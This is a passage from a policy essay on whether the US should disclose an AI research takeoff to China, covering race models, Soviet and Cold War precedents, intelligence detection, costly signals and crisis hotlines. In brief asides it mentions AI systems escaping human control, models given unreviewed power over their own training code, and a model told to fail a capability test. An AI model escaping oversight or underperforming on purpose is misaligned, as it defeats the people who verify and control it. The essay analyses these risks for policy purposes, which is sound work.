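Other research gives reason to doubt that a laggard would give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), in which a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more but added to a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analysis, they found that players took more risks after falling behind and after seeing an opponent take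 one. Those patterns need another test, and a minister with a country to protect may act differently.

### What newer models add

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a situation close to a takeoff disclosure, in which a laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people able to defend against it. The warning doesn't describe the laboratory's general progress, but a rival can guess at it because advanced projects produce more dangerous findings. The rival therefore learns both that speeding up is riskier than it thought and that it may be falling behind. In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

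That figure falls to 8 percent of public warnings if laboratories can also warn defenders in secret. This remedy would be hard to apply between governments. Beijing would be both the defender and the competitor, so a private call to Xi would work like one of Ding's public warnings. The results are more encouraging for laboratories that gain nothing from warning except a lower risk of a shared accident. Their warnings reduce the overall risk even though some rivals speed up, because these laboratories would keep quiet if warning increased the risk. This assumes that they judge the rival's reaction correctly, which a government in the first week of a takeoff might not.

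Secrecy can also encourage a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can agree without a contract to advance no faster than safety research does, because each expects the other to start racing if it discovers cheating. This agreement is harder to sustain when firms keep new models hidden. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the other can react. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, regularly disclosing internal progress would make a mutual slowdown easier to sustain, provided the disclosures began before either country was far ahead.

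More openness does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop for good but doubt that their rivals are rational enough to do the same. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, each firm may wait for the other to stop first, because it can see whether its rival has stopped. Washington and Beijing could likewise each wait for the other to begin a slowdown that both wanted.

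*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how states' fear of losing control affects whether they race. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to do extreme harm. As the expected harm rises, a mutual pause becomes possible if they trust each other, and eventually each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses and the laggard, which is less afraid, uses the opportunity to overtake it.

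The older model can show the same effect with one change. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. Suppose both teams value a disaster at −d rather than 0. The follower's comparison then gives the leader a safety of Δ(1 + d)/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, a d of 1 lowers the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent, and a d of 2.4 eliminates it. The d that matters is again the follower's, so persuading Beijing that loss of control would be a catastrophe for China could make an American takeoff safer.

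#### What the race models leave out

The laggard cannot attack in any of these models, which is why a wide lead looks so safe in them. In most of them, the two sides choose how fast to go but cannot bargain by offering inspections or a share of the benefits. The models also assume that each side knows how the other would use a victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead models a leading state whose intentions are hidden from its rival.

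The number of competitors also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and acknowledges that this leaves out private companies and smaller states. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with public information and both μ and e set to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. That is a reason to tell Beijing privately, because a public announcement would also alert every other laboratory. Companies may readily join a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race even when they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

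### What Moscow and Washington did

The Soviet atomic program is the clearest case of a crash effort that followed news of a rival's success. The historian David Holloway estimates that the program had about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). That May, its leaders asked for another 400 at the main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority, and in January 1946 he told the program's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were involved, about half of them looking for or mining uranium.

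People also died or fell ill because of the haste. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway (2004) reviews an account by Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in the industry for many years. Kruglov thought the urgency was justified but showed that it damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety.

The destruction of Hiroshima set off this expansion, after years of spy reports and Truman's hint at Potsdam had failed to do so. A quiet call about faster research might therefore provoke a weaker reaction than a public display of what the new system could do. Some racing would also happen without any call. The Independent, in a review of Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb, argues that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb, because that research already had its own momentum.

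American leaders reacted strongly to surprise too. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how he reversed this after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In December an American rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. But an Army team that the administration had passed over for the job already had a suitable rocket, so the United States was able to put its first satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. By the mid-1960s NASA was spending more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

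The "missile gap" of the same years began when Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought Moscow might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that Moscow had four, while they had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength.

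Their own figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning the truth. By 1961 the missile programs had money, factories and political supporters, and a correction could no longer stop them. An American president who exaggerated a takeoff to impress Beijing could start something similar, and correcting the claim a year later might not stop it.

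### What could China speed up within months?

The Soviet program was also short of uranium, and the United States hoped this would hold it back. In August 1945 Moscow did not know where it would find enough. That December General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled around 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. Soviet geologists found large deposits in eastern Germany the next year, and Moscow tested a bomb in 1949.

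Advanced chips are harder to get than ore. A new chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that other countries can refuse to sell. If a takeoff lasted only months, China would have to respond mostly with the chips it already had, plus whatever it could smuggle in or rent abroad.

China could use its chips differently. Suppose Chinese companies spend 40 percent of their computing power on research and 60 percent on serving customers. Moving half of the customers' share to research would increase research computing by 75 percent, but it would make services slower or more expensive for customers. Beijing could also pool several companies' chips for one project. Engineers would then have to make different kinds of chips work together, often in data centers far apart, which might take up much of the time the project was meant to save. Even if China doubled its research computing, it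 would remain well behind the United States in computing power.

Skipping safety tests would bring a smaller gain. If tests take up three weeks of a four-month development cycle, dropping them would shorten the cycle by less than a fifth. Laboratories that do little testing would gain even less. They could still remove other precautions, for example by giving models wider access to company computers or letting them change their own training code without review.

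Theft would be the quickest way to catch up. A stolen model would save China the computing power needed to train it, although running many copies would still take a lot of chips. In the short term, a panicked Chinese response would probably be mostly espionage and looser supervision. Both are dangerous, but neither would necessarily bring China close enough to force the American company to cut its own tests. American officials might cut them anyway if they overestimated how quickly China was catching up. If the takeoff lasted several years, China would also have time to build factories, and the Soviet example would become more relevant.

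### If the news came from Beijing

If China disclosed a breakthrough, Washington would have much more room to speed up than Beijing would if the roles were reversed, because American companies could move huge numbers of chips from customer services to research within days. In the race model, China would be ahead in method but the United States would have far more chips, so China's lead would look narrow. A Chinese disclosure therefore seems more likely to start a race than an American one.

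American policy also suggests that the news would start a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that racing China on AI isn't worthwhile, but notes that the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to demand fewer barriers to innovation. If Trump heard that China had pulled ahead, he could give the laboratories priority for electricity and chips, waive pre-release tests, and cut off the advanced hardware China can still buy. Members of Congress who remember the American response to Sputnik as a success would probably support him.

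The executives who would have to run the race are less eager. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. If Beijing said only that a takeoff had begun, they would learn that their main competitor had not paused. If China stopped the takeoff before calling and let American experts confirm that it had stopped, the executives would have much of what they had asked for, though they would still need support from the president and from one another.

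## Would the rival find out anyway, and would it believe what it was told?

Whether Washington should tell Beijing about an American takeoff depends heavily on how likely Beijing is to find out anyway, which no government can know in advance. If Beijing would hear of it within a month, silence gains Washington a month and may lose it most of Beijing's trust. But a phone call creates new dangers if Beijing would never have heard of the takeoff otherwise. The choice also depends on whether Beijing would believe the call.

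### What a foreign intelligence service could see

Large data centers are relatively easy for a rival to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph a site that size during construction, and infrared images show its heat once it is running. A government trying to hide one could generate the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much electricity. The computing that chips deliver per watt also increases about 1.6-fold each year, so two years later the same work would need only about 50 megawatts.

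But the company would probably run a takeoff in existing data centers, which foreign analysts have been photographing for years, and a picture of the roof doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements of power use might reveal whether a site is developing AI or serving customers. Automated research would make the two harder to tell apart, because thousands of copies of a model writing code put much the same load on the chips as thousands of customers asking for help with their code.

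Changes in a company's behavior might reveal more. A company that moves chips from customers to research may ration its services or raise prices. A company may also stop advertising for research engineers, and its scientists may stop giving talks. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

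Precautions can also give a secret away. OpenAI and Anthropic are switching to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers, in early 2027. *OpenAI, Anthropic accelerate encryption overhaul to 2027* (Betz, 2026) reports that they brought the date forward after unreleased models exposed mathematical flaws in internet security. A Chinese analyst could infer from public reporting that the companies had better models than the ones they were selling. The companies evidently expect others to find the same flaws. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" in a joint statement quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

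#### An idea leaves few traces

A better algorithm running on computers the company already owns is the hardest thing to detect from outside. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 advances used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware used in the original experiments. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls computing on that scale effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could find every such cluster in the world.

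Those estimates leave out failed experiments and everything that companies never published. The amount of hardware that researchers use for an advance has also roughly doubled each year, and Barnett projects a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend holds. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher points out, so somebody has to test them on a big cluster. The idea that sets off a takeoff could appear on one unremarkable server. The takeoff itself would fill buildings that everyone can see, but outsiders would probably mistake it for ordinary work.

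Most plans for detecting secret AI projects focus on finding hidden buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Six would use satellites and five would monitor power consumption, but only two would track where AI researchers work. If a takeoff happened in a known building, someone inside the company would be a much better source than satellites or power data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that states may miss a secret project even if their intelligence services are looking for it. It suggests that whistleblowers may come forward because they fear the technology.

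A takeoff would also change the odds that the rival finds out. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced AI, which is a lot for a company to keep quiet. As AI takes over the research, fewer of them need to know what it is finding, so fewer people might reveal the work by moving house or complaining to a spouse. But the AI models' conversation logs would be valuable to any hacker.

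### The argument about observability

MAIM's threats of sabotage can work only if each side can tell when the other is close to a breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither side can do this reliably. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress when a new algorithm may matter more. Spies would have to watch many laboratories, and might miss progress that comes in quick bursts. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who can monitor a rival's work can usually steal it.

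These weaknesses could lead to two opposite mistakes. American analysts might raise a false alarm over chips that China was stockpiling for a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. AI Frontiers gives DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 as an example of a miss, because it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. DeepSeek had published a detailed account of the model underneath R1 a month earlier, so the surprise had more to do with inattention than with Chinese secrecy.

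Other critics agree about the threshold. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, expresses doubt that great powers would recognize the critical point before superintelligence arrived. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a Berkeley research institute that wants to halt the race, argues that nobody could monitor the theory's red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think spies would have time, because most projections put months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. In their view, the threat of sabotage could push both governments toward inspections they could accept.

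The problem isn't peculiar to MAIM, but that doesn't make it any smaller. Months may also be less time than they sound. An agent has to get a report out, analysts have to check it, and someone has to persuade a busy leader that this warning is different from earlier ones. If all this takes ten weeks, a four-month takeoff will be more than half over.

Poor observability helps a government keep a real takeoff secret, but it is dangerous for a government with nothing to hide, because its rival may wrongly conclude that a takeoff is under way. A president who has told Beijing promptly about real developments will find it easier to correct that mistake.

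### How leaky the companies are

American laboratories are probably not secure enough to keep a determined government out. RAND has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3. Their defenses may stop criminals but could fail against a foreign government's best hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security would not stop the most sophisticated state hackers or insiders.

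OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to keep spies out. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and tented areas in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities and will continue to. None of this shows how many spies got in. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, guesses with 90 percent confidence that both companies employ Chinese spies, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

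Chinese companies also study American models from outside, through distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Distillation gives Beijing a detailed picture of the models American companies sell, so a stolen memo about an internal model would stand out by comparison.

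RAND's scale measures how hard it is to steal a model. Finding out about a takeoff is much easier, because a spy needs only a slide from a staff meeting or an engineer who talks about the work, while a thief has to copy enormous files without setting off an alarm.

China would probably keep its secrets longer than the United States would. AI Frontiers says Chinese laboratories are likely to be much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the Chinese state faces fewer legal limits on surveillance of its citizens and has close ties to the leading companies. Many Chinese companies publish their models, which helps American analysts, but a company would presumably stop publishing once a takeoff was under way.

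#### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that the early history of nuclear weapons resembles many scenarios for advanced AI closely enough to make the espionage of that period worth studying. The American bomb project was one of the best-guarded secrets of the Second World War. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making, but the Soviet Union still found out about it. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in London obtained the findings of a secret British study that had judged a bomb feasible.

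The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, with the British team in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions, about six weeks before the Americans first tested it. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, independently gave them information about the same design. Both acted largely from conviction, so better pay would not have kept them loyal. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American bomb.

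American intelligence did far worse at tracking the Soviet bomb program. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviets tested one that August, and the Americans learned of it when an Air Force plane picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific. An AI takeoff would leave no such physical trace for a rival to detect.

The Soviet record also shows that stolen information isn't convincing by itself. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet program, worried that the reports might be a Western trick to make Moscow waste money, and his scientists repeated much of the American work to check it. A Chinese leader who received a spy's report of an American takeoff could have the same doubt, and a call from the American president would do much to settle it.

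### A break-even calculation

How likely must discovery be before telling the rival is the better choice? Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do 100 units of harm to the disclosing state and a panicked race would do 20. Nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose an attack counts as a loss of 100 and a race as a loss of 20. If telling the rival carries a 5 percent chance of an attack and a 50 percent chance of a race, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 15. If the government says nothing and the rival finds out, the rival is angrier and more suspicious, so the chances rise to, say, 10 and 60 percent, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 20, or 22. If the rival never finds out, the loss is zero.

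If the chance of discovery is q, silence has an expected loss of 22q, while telling has a loss of 15. Telling is therefore better when q exceeds 15/22, or about 68 percent. In general, the threshold is the loss from telling divided by the loss from a discovered secret.

| Assumption | Loss from telling | Loss from a discovered secret | Telling is better if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
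| Starting numbers | 15 | 22 | 68% |
| Discovery raises the attack risk to 15 percent | 15 | 27 | 56% |
| An attack costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 60 | 112 | 54% |
| Telling also brings help worth 4 | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| Discovery is no worse than disclosure | 15 | 15 | Never |

Under these assumptions, people who fear an attack above all should favor telling the rival, because concealment that is discovered doubles the risk of an attack but raises the risk of a race by only a fifth. The threshold, meaning the chance of discovery above which telling is better, would be 83 percent if only the race mattered, and it falls toward 50 percent as the harm from an attack grows.

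The result depends most on whether being found out is worse than disclosing the breakthrough. If it isn't, disclosure is never the better choice, since silence at least offers a chance of avoiding any reaction. Being found out may be worse because a rival that uncovers a secret will suspect the motive for keeping it. But a rival that relies on a spy's report will also be less certain than one that has heard from the president, and a government in doubt has less reason to attack. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the quality of the leak. A vague rumor might do less harm than a call, while a stolen plan for using the system against China would do far more.

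The longer a takeoff lasts, the more likely the rival is to discover it. If the chance of discovery is 15 percent in any given month, it reaches 48 percent within four months and 73 percent within eight. Under the starting numbers, silence is therefore better for a short takeoff and disclosure for a long one. A government could also stay silent and call only when discovery looked close, but it would have to recognize that moment, and Washington didn't learn of Fuchs's spying in time.

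Given what is known about security at American laboratories, a chance above two-thirds that China would discover an American takeoff lasting most of a year seems plausible. A Chinese takeoff might stay hidden longer. The same calculation could therefore favor disclosure by Washington and secrecy by Beijing, even if both governments had the same fears.

### Why the rival might not believe it

If a president told Xi that America meant no harm, the assurance would be what game theorists call cheap talk. Xi would learn nothing from it, because a president who was planning an attack would say the same thing. The theft accusations of 2026 make such assurances even harder to believe. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to the incident channel, even though that channel is only for accidents.

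Chinese officials would suspect that the call might be a bluff, meant to frighten Beijing into concessions or into wasting money on a race it had already lost. The Pentagon planned a similar deception in the early 1980s, when it prepared to set off explosives in a target missile during tests of an interceptor so that a near miss would look like a hit to Soviet observers. Congressional investigators found in 1994 that the plan had existed, but found no evidence that the Pentagon had faked the one successful test.

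The call might also understate the caller's progress. AI Frontiers points out that a state close to superintelligence would have good reason to do this, to avoid sabotage. If Washington said "our research is going twice as fast," Beijing might assume it was really going ten times as fast.

Beijing might suspect that an American call is a trap. If Chinese experts asked detailed questions, they would reveal how far their own laboratories have got. If Beijing accepted inspectors in return for information, American intelligence would learn where China's best computers are. Xi's advisers may even refuse to let anyone open an attached file.

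The United States could show that it isn't bluffing by demonstrating what its system can do, for instance by having it solve a hard problem that Chinese scientists chose. But no demonstration can prove that it isn't holding back a stronger system. Iraq had a similar problem in December 2002, when it gave UN inspectors a declaration of some 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. The declaration was essentially true, but the American government did not believe it and invaded three months later.

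### What could make a message credible

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile intentions would be unwilling to take. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that American intentions are peaceful, and the United States shuts its main research site for a month. If a peaceful government would do that 80 percent of the time and a hostile one 20 percent, Beijing should raise its estimate to 63 percent. If a hostile government would do it 60 percent of the time, because it was so far ahead that it could spare a month, the estimate should rise only to 36 percent. The further ahead a country is, the larger the sacrifice it has to make to be believed.

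Beijing could check from orbit whether a site had shut down, without anyone's permission, because the site would stop giving off heat. A slowdown in research would be much harder to see if the site kept serving customers. Even if one site shut down, the company might have moved the work to another.

The Soviet Union tried a similar gesture in August 1985, when it stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda. The next summer, Moscow let American scientists working with a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near its main test site, and they could confirm that no tests were taking place there. Washington kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Americans had good evidence that the pause was real, but their government did not want to join it.

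One way to check a rival's claims is to send inspectors. South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It let inspectors go wherever they wanted and gave them its production records, which they compared with the uranium it still had. Inspectors at an AI company would have less to count. They could read the logs of past experiments and ask staff about who decides what to try next. But the company could show them last year's model, and American officials would worry about what the inspectors took home. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so.

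The two countries could share results from a test to which both had contributed questions, so that neither could prepare the answers in advance. A good score would prove that the system was at least that capable, but a poor score would prove little, because the company could have tested a weaker model or told its best one to fail.

*Verification of computing use.* Inspectors would check for themselves what a company's chips were doing. Scher catalogs 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, from resident auditors to rewards for whistleblowers. In one of the more promising methods, an AI would read a company's code and report only whether the code broke the rules, so that no foreigner saw it. The inspectors would still have to make sure that they had all the code and that nobody had tampered with the AI. Several of the 28 methods are not ready to use. Most also depend on an agreement signed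 by both sides, and a president facing a takeoff would have no time to negotiate one.

A disclosure is more believable when it agrees with what the rival's spies report. This agreement requires nothing extra from the disclosing state and may be the best evidence available on short notice. If Chinese agents have reported that one company's research sped up in February, a message giving the same month will seem credible, while one giving May will do lasting damage to trust. When Truman mentioned his new weapon at Potsdam, Stalin already knew enough to notice how much the president was leaving out. The safest course is to write as though Beijing had read the file, although confirming a detail also tells Beijing which of its agents to trust.

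Few of these tools existed between the two governments in December 2026.

| Source of credibility | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | Both countries use them, without the other's consent |
| Test results | Companies publish some for released models, but few for internal ones |
| Shared testing methods | Bessent expects an exchange, but neither government has announced one |
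| Limits on AI research or computing | Neither government has agreed to any |
| Official visits to each other's laboratories | Neither government has announced an arrangement |
| Verification of computing use | Researchers have proposals, some of them not ready |

The exchange Bessent described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* would at least help the two sides understand each other's scores. For now, the disclosing state would have to rely on steps it could take alone, such as shutting a site, and on whatever its rival had already learned.

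### A sample message

Suppose an American president decides to tell Xi about a takeoff. The message might read:

> AI systems now do most of the research at one American company, and have since about February. We estimate that this has made the company's progress two to four times faster, and we do not know how long that will last. We have seen no sign that the systems have escaped human control, and we have not connected them to our nuclear forces. At noon today the company shut down its largest research site, in Texas, for 30 days. Your scientists may choose problems for the system and watch it solve them. We ask for nothing in exchange for this information. If anything we do looks to you like preparation for an attack, ask us about it before you respond.

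The opening sentence reveals that a takeoff is possible with today's chips, which is the information most likely to start a Chinese crash program. It offers no proof, but Chinese intelligence can compare the date with its own reports. Leaving out the company's name is probably pointless, because Chinese analysts will know who runs the largest site in Texas. A president who plans to shut a particular building might as well name its owner and get credit for candor.

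Beijing can use the estimate of speed to judge roughly how long it has before it falls far behind, which could calm or alarm its generals. The estimate proves little today, but in giving a range the Americans commit to a claim that Chinese spies may be able to check later, so a government that meant to lie would take a risk by including it.

Beijing has little reason to believe the sentence on control and nuclear forces, because a hostile government would write the same thing and Beijing cannot inspect American nuclear command. The wording still matters, because by writing "We have seen no sign" the Americans acknowledge that they are relying on their own tests and might be wrong. A flat promise that the systems were under control would sound stronger, but it would prove false if one of them escaped.

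The shutdown is the only act in the message that requires a sacrifice, and Beijing could begin checking it within a day. But it proves only that one site has stopped operating, not that the company's other sites have or that the president will extend the pause when it ends. A saboteur could also learn from it which building matters most, so the company should have copies of everything elsewhere before the message goes out.

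The offer to Chinese scientists addresses the suspicion of a bluff. If they bring a problem that nobody has solved and the system solves it overnight, they will be convinced that it is powerful, but they won't be able to tell whether the company has a better system it hasn't shown them. The demonstration might also frighten Beijing more than the message reassured it. Some Chinese officials will suspect an attempt to recruit the scientists, and would probably prefer to send the problems without them.

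A message that asks for nothing is easy to write, though the president would be embarrassed to follow it a week later with a demand about Taiwan. Asking for nothing makes the call sound less like an ultimatum, but it may also make Chinese officials wonder why a rival would give away something so valuable. They will most likely conclude that Washington thought they were about to find out anyway.

The Americans reveal in the closing request that they worry about being misread. The request gives Beijing a reason to reply, though it doesn't prove what the Americans intend. If Beijing asked about a fire at a data center or an unusual movement of bombers, the question would give the Americans their first real evidence of how Xi had interpreted the message.

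## Would a message get through in a crisis?

Washington and Beijing have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defense ministries since 2008. In several crises China left American calls unanswered. A US president calling about an AI takeoff would have to plan for getting no answer, and for the message not being passed on to the officers who most need it.

### The Moscow–Washington link

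During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy in full. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. Because the cables were too slow, Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio, which saved hours but made his retreat public.

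The direct link opened in August 1963 and used teleprinters, not telephones. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. The designers preferred text because leaders can misjudge each other through an interpreter, and because a written message gives the recipient time to think and something to show advisers. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so they would soon notice a fault.

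The first crisis message came from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbors in June 1967. It arrived at the American terminal in the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled asking why the duty officer was calling him and not the president. Kosygin and Lyndon Johnson then exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, Johnson told Kosygin that carrier aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was entering the war. They could check what Johnson said against the movements they were tracking, but few statements about AI research could be checked this way.

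Leaders can still lie over a reliable hotline. Jimmy Carter used the Washington-Moscow hotline in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

### The lines to Beijing

The 1998 leaders' line connects the American and Chinese presidents by telephone, but aides usually arrange their calls and settle the topics in advance, so it works better for scheduled talks than for urgent warnings. The 2008 Defense Telephone Link depends even more on scheduling, since Elmgren and Koh say a call requires 48 hours' notice.

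Naval and air officers meet under the maritime agreement of 1998. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, where they reviewed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft and chose topics for 2027. These meetings help the officers learn each other's habits, but nobody can use them to raise an alarm between sessions.

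Messages sent through an embassy travel more slowly than phone calls but are much harder to block. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised that American missiles would leave Turkey. The promise, which stayed secret for years, helped end the crisis because Dobrynin knew that Kennedy was speaking for the president.

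Scientists and former officials also talk unofficially. Ruhl mentions a group of leading AI scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 and jointly warned that unsafe AI might threaten human existence within their lifetimes. Members of such a group could call one another quickly and would understand each other easily. But an unofficial messenger can mislead both sides about whom he speaks for. In the same week of October 1962, a Soviet intelligence officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed a settlement with an American television reporter. Feklisov was apparently acting without instructions, but officials in Washington believed the terms came from Khrushchev.

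#### The unsigned memorandum

In September 2026, the two governments promised a memorandum on military crisis communication, the latest attempt to improve these arrangements. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported before the summit that the two sides were discussing better channels. Afterwards, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026), the militaries agreed to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible".

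They appear not to have signed by early December. A working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the group discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The United States sent a Pentagon director for China policy, and China sent a senior colonel who is deputy head of a regional bureau. Officials of that rank can draft an agreement, but more senior officials would have to conclude it.

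On November 15, the Russian magazine Profile, in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that negotiators hoped to finish a memorandum on preventing military incidents before the Shenzhen summit, but that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing them down. If so, the delay came from the United States, which has usually been the side complaining about unanswered calls. The summit ended without an announcement that the memorandum had been signed. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued there does not set up a line of communication either, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

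The next occasion might be a visit to China by the American defense secretary and the Pacific commander. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) records that the Chinese defense ministry's spokesperson, asked about reports that such a trip might happen soon, neither confirmed nor denied them.

A signed agreement would help less than people might expect. The two defense ministries agreed on rules for crisis communication in 2015, but those rules did not keep the telephone link in use in 2022.

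### Four crises

#### Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Bill Clinton apologized in public, but calls on the leaders' line went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Clinton until May 14. By then, crowds had thrown stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and China had suspended military contacts.

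In June a senior American diplomat, Thomas Pickering, flew to Beijing and explained the targeting error step by step. The Chinese government rejected the explanation. It could also reject an American president's account of a genuine AI accident that had harmed China, however detailed the account was.

#### Hainan, 2001

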